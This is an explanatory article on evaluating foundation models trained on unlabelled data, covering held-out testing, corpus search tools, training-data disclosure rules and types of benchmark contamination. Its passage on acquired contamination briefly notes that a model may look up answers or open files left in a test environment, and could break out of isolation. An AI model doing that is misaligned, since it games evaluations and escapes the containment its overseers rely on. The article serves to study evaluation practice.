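# Testing foundation models trained on very large unlabelled datasets

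## Why unlabelled training data changes how a model is tested

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Examples include the model behind ChatGPT and models that work with images, sound or several kinds of data at once. Most of their training data is unlabelled, meaning nobody has marked what each document is about or which statements in it are right, and nobody has read most of it. Testing such a model means finding out how well it will do the work somebody wants from it, and the usual machine-learning method for that was developed around labelled data.

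### Supervised learning and the held-out set

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its answer. A developer training a model to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays might collect 20,000 images, pay radiologists to label each one, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. A good match is weak evidence that the model works, because a model that had only memorized the labels would score perfectly on those images and fail on new patients. So before training, the developer sets aside some labelled images, called the held-out set, and scores the finished model on them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in an essay that shares its title with his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on.

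Suppose the finished model gets a fraction e of all X-rays from a given source wrong. If each held-out image is an independent draw from that source, the model gets it wrong with probability e. The share of errors over n images is then an unbiased estimate of e, with a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n). For example, 80 errors on 1,000 held-out images give an estimate of 8 percent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so held-out testing works as well for a huge neural network as for a simple formula.

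The test does need its images to come from the same source as the training images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because a model picks up correlations but can't tell which are causal. The paper lists flaws from past data-science competitions, including a medical dataset in which the make of the scanner correlated with the disease. A model can learn to recognise the scanner. If the held-out images come from the same hospital, the correlation holds there too, so 8 percent is still the right figure for that hospital, but it may be badly wrong for another one nearby.

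The method also needs test images that played no part in building the model, a requirement developers have always applied loosely. They reuse the same benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models, for years and keep whichever changes raise the score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that such reuse, on its face, invalidates the statistical guarantee. The reuse did less damage than statisticians feared. Sculley and colleagues cite work in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. The accuracy figures carried over less well, as Hardt notes. The method had therefore held up under heavy reuse of test items before foundation models arrived, but in a setting where those items at least stayed out of the training set.

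### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data. For text, the model reads the beginning of a passage and predicts what comes next. Its unit is the token, usually a word or part of one; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the training procedure tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

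L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "Rain fell on the roof", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model assigns the following probabilities (invented for the example, with natural logarithms):

| Text so far | Next token | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Rain | 0.001 | 6.91 |
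| Rain | fell | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Rain fell | on | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Rain fell on | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Rain fell on the | roof | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The loss for the sentence is about 15.4. If further training raises the probability of "roof" from 0.04 to 0.40, the loss falls by log 10, or 2.3, to about 13.1. This short sentence provides five training targets without an annotator because the next word is already in the text, as course notes from Calvin University point out.

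Filling such gaps well takes a surprising amount of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples. A model completes "The square root of 4 is" better if it has learned some arithmetic. Text that mostly continues "The professor said that" with "he" can teach a model to associate professors with men.

Models can learn from unlabelled images in a similar way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the US Air Force requested, describes the general method of removing something from an example and training the model to restore it. For instance, a developer can remove the colour from a photograph and train the model to predict it, using the original photograph as the answer.

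Unlike a radiologist's label, these targets only record what the text said next, which may be false. *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team's (2026) technical report on six language models, describes each token as a label for the text before it, and treats a document containing "2+2=5" as one wrong label among many good ones. For that reason, the team left most of its machine-written training text unchecked. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but testers could not use the same text as an answer key, the set of reference answers used to score a model's outputs.

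### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous training corpus, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model for use, with examples that people choose. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, as the chapter *Large Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook explains. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, usually by a person. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic check rewards success.

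Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion on more specialised material and a further 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so pretraining used roughly 130 times as much text. For a second model in the same paper, the ratio is more than 200 to one.

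The stages of training are not sharply separated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition. Pretraining corpora also no longer consist only of raw web text. Four of the K2 Team's models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Worked solutions to problems make up nearly 17 percent of the corpus. "Unlabelled" therefore means that the training procedure doesn't need labels, though the corpus still contains many questions with answers.

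### What changes for the tester

Most directly, an unlabelled dataset has no labelled slice to set aside for testing. A developer can hold back some text and measure the loss on it, as the K2 Team did for each of its main kinds of data. This is a valid held-out test of next-token prediction, but few people want next-token prediction for its own sake, and loss is an unreliable guide to the abilities they do want. During midtraining of one of the team's smaller models, the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, dropped by about 28 percentage points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, dropped by about 15, without a corresponding jump in training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next measurement.

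The same team found a way to predict benchmark scores from losses, but only by fitting a regression to earlier models whose scores on 13 benchmarks it already knew, so the method still depended on answer keys. Post-training data partly solves this problem because it contains chosen responses, some of which a developer can hold back for testing. However, these held-out examples resemble the ones the developer selected for training, and users may ask for different things.

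Another difficulty is that nobody names the intended tasks during pretraining. For the X-ray classifier, the labels define the task, the hospital's files supply typical inputs, and the error rate is an obvious score. Next-token loss doesn't determine the task, the typical inputs or how to score the outputs. The National Academies committee listed translation, speaker identification, cleaning up noisy communications and summarising intelligence reports as early candidates for Air Force use. A single model might serve several of these tasks, and each needs its own inputs and its own definition of a good output.

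With unlabelled training data, it is hard even to state the requirement that test and training data come from the same source. Sculley and colleagues argue that when the possible inputs include every string of text up to some length, asking whether two sets of inputs have the same distribution is close to meaningless. In practice, testers combine many tasks into one benchmark and rank models by their total score. Hardt warns that these rankings are less stable than earlier ones, so much so that adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

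The corpus is also too large for people to read. The K2 Team used software to annotate 7.75 billion web documents, containing 6.75 trillion tokens, by quality and topic. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one person would need about 169,000 years to read those documents once, working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A thousand readers would need 169 years, and this covers only the annotated web text.

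Reading a random sample of the training documents reveals common faults quickly but can easily miss rare ones. A one-in-a-million sample of the 7.75 billion documents contains about 7,750, which one reader could finish in about two months of working days. The K2 Team built a tool for showing its staff random documents and counted this among its most valuable practices, because it exposed many faults in the data pipelines. But if the answer to a test question appears in 1,000 of the 7.75 billion documents, a one-in-a-million sample has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including any of them.

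Rare documents matter because training data and public tests come from the same web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes three ways that test material can get into training data. Researchers post test sets on public sites, where web crawlers collect them. Other test sets use material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles in a reading test. Anyone who tests a commercial model also sends it the questions, which the company may store and train on later. The K2 Team adds two more sources of overlap, which are synthetic text that a model wrote from benchmark problems and public training datasets that happen to include the test portion of a benchmark. When the team searched its own corpus, it found matches in at most 0.026 percent of the documents from any one data source, but the corpus was so large that the team still removed 88,625 documents.

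Researchers call this problem contamination. Sculley and colleagues use the basic definition, in which evaluation datasets appear in training data, while *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) limits it to pretraining data. A slightly wider definition is more useful to testers because it covers test items, and any other information that gives away their answers, at any stage of training. A forum post that solves a test problem in different words does as much harm as a copy, and so does a test item in the post-training data.

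The boundary between training and test data is not always sharp. The second model in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* was post-trained on data that included synthetic questions based on the training portion of GSM8K. That is a legitimate use of a training set, but it gives the model an advantage on the GSM8K test over one trained without such questions. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder. The developer of the X-ray classifier knew exactly which images it had been trained on. Someone who tests a foundation model from outside usually does not know what its training data contained, so a high score could come from skill, prior exposure or both.

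### The claim that testing becomes simpler

In its report, the National Academies committee noted that self-supervised learning avoids the cost of labelling and wrote that this "can greatly simplify data curation for both training and testing". The claim is easy to accept for training, because the developer no longer pays someone to label each example. For testing, it clearly holds in one kind of case, where the data already contain the answers. To test how well a model restores colour to photographs, for example, a developer needs only new colour photographs. The committee also expected that each application built on a trained and tested base model would need less testing than one built from scratch.

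However, the committee warned in the same section that methods for testing foundation models were still in development, and that existing methods were "highly human-intensive". If so, some of the labour saved on labels goes into writing test questions and judging the outputs. The committee also described the models as black boxes with hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure began in the base model or in the adaptation. A tester who cannot inspect a model's workings has to try many inputs, which requires more test data.

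The committee wrote that adaptations will probably share the failures and biases of their base model, so an organisation that builds many applications on one model may find the same weakness in all of them. One thorough test of the base could therefore benefit every application and reduce the testing each one needs. But any weakness that test missed would also reach every application, and each would have been tested more lightly on the assumption that the base was sound.

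Finally, the committee observed that commercial foundation models generally train on huge collections of uncurated internet data, where an adversary could plant material. This complicates the promise of simpler curation, because data that needs no labels can be used without anyone looking at it, and testers then have to deal with whatever it contains.

The committee also found in 2023 that no metrics existed for the effect of large foundation models on the applications built from them. That finding is dated, since testers have since produced many benchmarks. The claim about simpler testing is harder to judge because the committee gave no figure for the saving or for the extra labour, and the balance between them must vary with the use. The claim looks right where labels were most of the cost of a test and the data supplies its own answers, but much weaker where the tester must decide what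 to ask, establish the correct answer and make sure that the model has not already seen it.

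## Finding out what a model was trained on

An evaluator who has a model's training data can search it for test questions. A few developers publish the whole corpus, and their models are called open-data models. For any other model, the evaluator depends on what the developer discloses, by choice or because a law requires it. These disclosures mostly describe whole sources of data, so they are little help in finding out whether the model was trained on a particular document.

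### Published corpora

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an open-data model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data for the 32-billion-parameter chat version at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.7 million documents from post-training. With this data, evaluators can check whether a benchmark question is in the corpus, at what stage of training it was used and, in most cases, which web page it came from. They can also measure things the developer never reported, such as the share of text in Welsh.

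One way to inspect so large a corpus is to read a random sample. Suppose the sample covers a share f of the corpus, and k documents in the corpus are relevant to the test. Each relevant document escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so all k escape with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a corpus holds 250 relevant documents, a 1 percent sample has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one. If it holds only 10, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and the evaluator would have to inspect 26 percent of the corpus to raise it to 95 percent. When a 1 percent sample contains no relevant documents, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the corpus holds fewer than about 300.

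Meeting a document is also not the same as recognising it. A forum post about two trains leaving two stations looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that it solves a question in a maths benchmark. If the inspector recognises a relevant document with probability r, then f in the formula becomes f × r. For a 1 percent sample, the chance of finding at least one relevant document is then:

| Relevant documents in the corpus | Inspector recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
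|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 250 | 92% | 71% | 22% |

In practice, r may be low. One percent of the OLMo 2 data is 46 billion tokens, which would take one person more than a thousand working years to read. Software therefore has to do most of the inspection, and it flags only what someone has programmed it to find. An evaluator has to search the whole corpus to find out whether it contains a particular question.

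### Searching a corpus for a phrase

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts every occurrence of a phrase in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens in a fraction of a second. It relies on a data structure called a suffix array. Take a corpus of six words, "the cat saw the cat run". A suffix is the text from any one word to the end, so this corpus has six of them, which the engine sorts alphabetically:

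| Place in the sorted list | Suffix starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat run |
| 2 | 2 | cat saw the cat run |
| 3 | 6 | run |
| 4 | 3 | saw the cat run |
| 5 | 4 | the cat run |
| 6 | 1 | the cat saw the cat run |

Wherever "the cat" occurs in the corpus, a suffix begins with those words, and sorting puts all such suffixes next to each other, here in places 5 and 6. To find the first one, the engine compares the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the first match, and repeats. About 41 halvings reduce a list of 1.4 trillion entries to one. The engine finds the last match the same way. It then calculates the number of occurrences from the two places and reads their locations in the corpus from the second column.

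The real index works with tokens. For each token it stores two bytes of text and a five-byte position instead of the suffix itself, which comes to about 10 terabytes for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. One machine with 128 processors built that index in two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The team indexed four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total and put a search page for them on the web.

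These indexes are somewhat useful for closed models too, because developers draw on much the same web. A match in a public corpus shows that a crawler could have collected the question, but not that a particular developer kept it in the training data.

OLMoTrace, which runs on infini-gram, finds the stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, leaving out any that run across a sentence break or form part of a longer match. Many of these are stock phrases. To remove them, the system multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in its developers' speed test.

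For each stretch, OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if more than ten match. It merges overlaps and ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and answer. The user sees the answer with the matching stretches highlighted, next to a panel of documents. Each document first appears as an 80-token snippet around the match, which the user can expand to 500 tokens. In the speed test, tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds.

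Users still have to read the documents and judge the matches. In one example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found a post-training document that matched one step of the solution, calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. Many combinatorics exercises contain that step, so the match is very weak evidence that the model had seen this problem.

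A lack of highlights doesn't prove much either, because OLMoTrace discards most matches before displaying any. An evaluator who wants to rule out that a particular question was in the training data should search the index directly, though exact search misses reworded copies. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each new name broke the match, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. A match also doesn't show that the document caused the model's answer.

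### What developers report

Most developers don't publish their training corpus, so evaluators turn to technical reports and to shorter documents called model cards. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) audited what these documents disclose about pretraining. It covered 41 entries from 17 model families, each entry a release or a group of variants, and scored them on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating of AI companies. A language model, GPT-5.6, gathered evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every score against the sources. The second author worked from the first one's records, so the audit doesn't measure how often two independent scorers would agree.

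The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Developers stated the size of the corpus for 37 of the 41 entries, but only three entries met the criterion for a breakdown by subject area and two for a breakdown by language. None met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests. Developers who had measured overlap for only a few benchmarks got no credit.

Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten of the families, 24 pairs in all. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion it sampled from each, while its later reports gave only broad descriptions or proportions by category. Llama 3.1 still scored 8 points to Llama 2's 6, because Meta described its data processing and hardware more fully. But it no longer earned credit for disclosing the languages in the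 corpus and any use of customers' data. These changes leave an evaluator looking for test questions worse off, because details of the filtering are little help to someone who doesn't know what text went in. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Other model families also lost points. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. OLMo 3 had the same total as OLMo 2, but it lost points on reporting which other models it depended on and how much computation the final training run used. A lost point means only that the later release's documents didn't meet the criterion. Islam and Zaman don't conclude that developers withdrew documents or changed their practices.

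All 41 entries have published weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Weights don't include a list of training documents, so a developer can release them and keep the corpus private. For 27 of the entries, developers released little of the data and code behind the weights. None of these 27 gave outsiders enough information to recreate the data, and only one met the criterion for naming its main public datasets. The other 14, which had much more of their data and code open, all scored higher, though this is partly because of how Islam and Zaman defined the groups.

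The audit left out models that companies offer only as a service, but the index covers several of them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though 55 of the indicators were new. Companies earned 31 percent of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data. They earned 15 percent for describing the data's properties, such as size and languages, and eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned nothing in that category. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

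Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data. That is plausible, but IBM earned every available point in both data categories, so a large company can disclose much more than most do.

### Summaries required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, open-source or not, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers every stage of training:

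| Subject | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3 percent of the public datasets used for that type of data, and a general description of the rest |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
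| Licensed data | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models generated it |

Small companies can list fewer domains. Every developer must also give the month of its most recent data, but none has to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works. The Commission designed the form largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting developers' trade secrets. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these summaries, argues that this design means a reader can learn little from any one of them. The middle band for text, for example, covers corpora that differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000.

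The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of its training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from other developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus, a Swiss open-data model, scored 93 percent for transparency, compared with 33 percent for Phi-4. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

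More summaries had appeared by 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had all published something, but researchers had trouble finding it, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and still reports vague and incomplete answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

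California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that revealed little about specific datasets.

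Even a complete and accurate summary of either kind can't show whether a model saw a particular test question. If a benchmark's questions sit in a GitHub repository and a developer's summary lists github.com, the developer may still have skipped that repository or filtered the questions out. If the summary doesn't list github.com, the questions may still have come from a smaller site, from users or from an unnamed public dataset. Unnamed datasets can be very large. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would not have to name a dataset of 200 billion tokens, the size of C4, which is one of the four corpora in the infini-gram index.

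A summary can still narrow the search. If it names a public dataset, an evaluator can look for the question there. If it gives the date of the most recent data, questions newer than that date can't be in the corpus, unless the developer has continued training since. The summary's answer about users' data helps show whether questions that testers send to the company's own service could be used in later training.

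## Choosing where test items come from

An evaluator who can't find out what went into a model's training data can still choose test items that the model is unlikely to have seen. How well this works depends on how an answer might reach the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes, ordered so that the usual remedy for each one doesn't block the next. In the fifth, the answer reaches the model during the test session, so they use "contamination" more broadly than researchers who limit it to training data.

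### Five ways an answer can reach a model

Direct contamination occurs when the test item itself gets into the training data, for example through a copy on GitHub. Paraphrases and translations also count. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with only 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items. The remedy is to keep the items and their answers off the web, or to remove them from the training data. Neither step affects the documents the test's author took the answers from.

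In derivative contamination, a model learns answers from the public documents a test is based on. For example, researchers might use published case reports to write a private test about which gene causes a patient's disease. Even if the questions never leak, a model trained on those reports can recall which gene goes with which symptoms. This is hard to avoid in medicine and law, where a correct answer usually has to be supported by a public document. Test authors can record whether each item's source is public and write items that require several sources at once, but a later event may still reveal the answer.

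Temporal contamination occurs when the training data describe an outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example "will country X enter a recession by Q4 2023?" A model whose training data end in 2022 has to forecast the answer, but a model trained on news from 2024 may recall it, even if the question appears nowhere in its corpus.

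A vague memory of the outcome is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie measure a forecast's error as (P − Y)², where P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They assume that leaked information pulls the model's honest forecast, H, part of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

The error then shrinks from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². For an event that happened, an honest forecast of 40 percent has an error of 0.36. If leaked information pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The remedy is to ask only about matters still undecided at the training cutoff, the date after which no data entered the corpus. *Proof of Time* (2026) does this for judgments of research ideas, using citations and awards that appear only later.

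A new test item can still follow a pattern that is common in the training data, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. If a corpus contains thousands of word problems about trains, a model may solve the next one by putting new numbers into a familiar solution. As an example, they cite *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which models with high scores on arithmetic word problems often failed once the researchers renamed the characters, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. The remedy is to alter items without changing the skill they require, and to report scores on both the original and altered versions.

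This is the most debatable of the five types. A pupil who has practised a thousand train problems has normally learned something, and few teachers would call that cheating. Angulo and colleagues accept that the line between learning and cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure, and they set no general threshold.

In acquired contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web or opening a file that the evaluator left in the test environment. No choice of items prevents this, so the evaluator has to cut off network access, remove answers from the environment and read the transcripts afterwards. A capable model may still break out of the isolated environment.

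The categories are easier to define than to apply. Two outside coders checked 29 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for signs that the evaluators had addressed each type of contamination. For acquired contamination, the coders agreed on only 55 percent of the documents. Their disagreements were often over whether it could have occurred in that test at all. After an adjudicator settled the disputes in a larger set of 38 documents, none was found to address all five types.

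### Public benchmarks and private sets

Evaluators have five main sources of test items:

| Source | Main cost | What it guards against | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Very little | Nothing by itself | All five types |
| Private set | Writing the items and earning outsiders' trust | Direct contamination, while the items stay secret | The other four |
| Items newer than the training cutoff | Constant replacement | Direct contamination, and temporal if the answer is also new | Distributional and acquired, and derivative if the source is old |
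| Altered old items | Checking that each answer still holds | Recall of the original wording | Derivative, temporal and acquired, and some distributional |
| Items from a generator | Programming, and a narrow range of tasks | Direct contamination | Distributional, if developers train on similar items, and acquired |

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and look for mistakes in it, as OpenAI did when it found faulty checks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. But developers can also train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the twenty problems, the chance of that split would have been about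 1 in 185,000. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 had memorized solutions, though the older problems may also have been easier.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring rules, and making its design public, including what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their precedent is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Without a public design, outsiders can't tell whether the organisation behind a test has shaped it to suit its own models or its paying clients.

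Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing pupils. A pupil remembers a few questions after an exam, but the provider of a commercial model receives all of them in full. The provider doesn't receive the answers, but anyone who kept the questions could write a new answer key. After a test set has been used on several commercial models, it stays private only if each provider keeps its promises about data.

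Even when test items are kept perfectly secret, other training data can give a model an advantage on them, as a case from July 2026 shows. The coding company Cursor had trained a model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor also runs CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as an internal suite of tasks taken from real sessions in Cursor's editor. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor didn't know how large the advantage was, and it left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. It has since reported a score for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

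Cursor did not report that the test items had leaked. If some of the tasks come from work on Cursor's own code, the snapshot is a source of derivative contamination, or of direct contamination if it also included the finished solutions. The training data also contained trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how people use its tools on their code. CursorBench draws its tasks from the same kind of activity, so the model may also have had a distributional advantage. Cursor controlled both the benchmark and the training data and still failed to keep them separate. An outside evaluator would have been unlikely to discover the overlap without the footnote.

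Private sets might at least stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined this for 60 text benchmarks, 56 public and four private. They measured saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, the saturation index is

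S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The saturation index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with the noise. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on private test sets alone. Age and size were better predictors. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks that experts had put together were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

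Four private benchmarks are too few to support much of a conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7 to 93 percent. The total of 29 also depends on how the team calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, it treated a test of n items as though it had only √n. If the best model scores 90 percent on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 85 percent, the test has an index of about 0.8 (highly saturated) when counted as 20 items, but about 0.01 when counted as 400. The choice barely affects how benchmarks rank by saturation, but only 18 percent of them stay in the same one of the study's five bands.

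A larger problem for the question of secrecy is that a test can saturate without being contaminated, because scores also bunch together when models have learned to do the task. Keeping a test private can't prevent that. The study is a reason to expect that private tests will saturate, but it is very weak evidence about whether they stay uncontaminated.

### Items newer than the model

A model can't have memorized questions and answers that are newer than all of its training data, but evaluators have to keep producing new ones. *LiveBench* (2024) is a set of about 1,000 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and reasoning. Its maintainers planned to replace a sixth of the questions on average in each monthly update, which would replace the whole set in about six months. They replaced 132 questions in the second update.

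At any one time, most of the questions are therefore not new. If a model's training data end just before an update that replaces a sixth of the 1,000 questions, only about 167 are certain to be newer than the data. If exposure to the other questions raised the model's score on them by 12 percentage points, its total score would rise by 10. LiveBench reduces this risk by delaying publication of the questions from its latest update, according to the *LiveBench* page maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

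LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming contests, has aged more visibly. Its newest version contains over 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025, according to the *LiveCodeBench* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models. Training data collected from the web in 2026 could include all of these problems. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5 percent and the fifth-placed model had 88.7 percent. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the test can barely separate them. Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases because scores have saturated. Models have become much better at programming since 2023, which probably accounts for most of the rise in scores, but results on problems this old can't establish that.

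Evaluators can limit a test to the latest problems, but having fewer problems makes scores noisier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model report from March, used 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. It also used two sets of 166 and 167 problems from a harder test, LiveCodeBench Pro, each covering roughly three months. If a model solves half of 166 problems, its score has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. New items can also require expensive labour. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had medallists from programming Olympiads annotate every problem.

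Zhang and Stadie show that checking for contamination by seeing whether a model does worse on problems from after its cutoff can mislead. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. They then split each model's questions at the median date and measured how far the model's forecasts beat those of a human crowd. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of leakage. More likely, a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its cutoff than about later months. This problem should matter less for programming puzzles, which rarely depend on recent news.

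The check can also miss contamination. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports no sharp drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, each point on its curves is the average over all problems from a given year onwards, which smooths out a drop. If a model solved 60 percent of the problems from each year between 2019 and 2023 and 40 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, with equal numbers every year, the averages would be 54, 53, 52, 50, 47, 40 and 40 percent. A sudden fall of 20 points would then look like a gradual decline with no step larger than 7 points.

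### Altered and generated items

The models tested on the altered arithmetic problems of 2024 may have scored lower because they had memorized the originals, or because they were bad at anything slightly unfamiliar. Developers have since replaced those models. Later work used the dates of problems to help distinguish the two explanations. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used 400 LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on those published after their training cutoffs. Another model, o4-mini, rewrote each problem so that the same algorithm still solved it. On the rewritten problems, scores showed no clear drop after the cutoffs.

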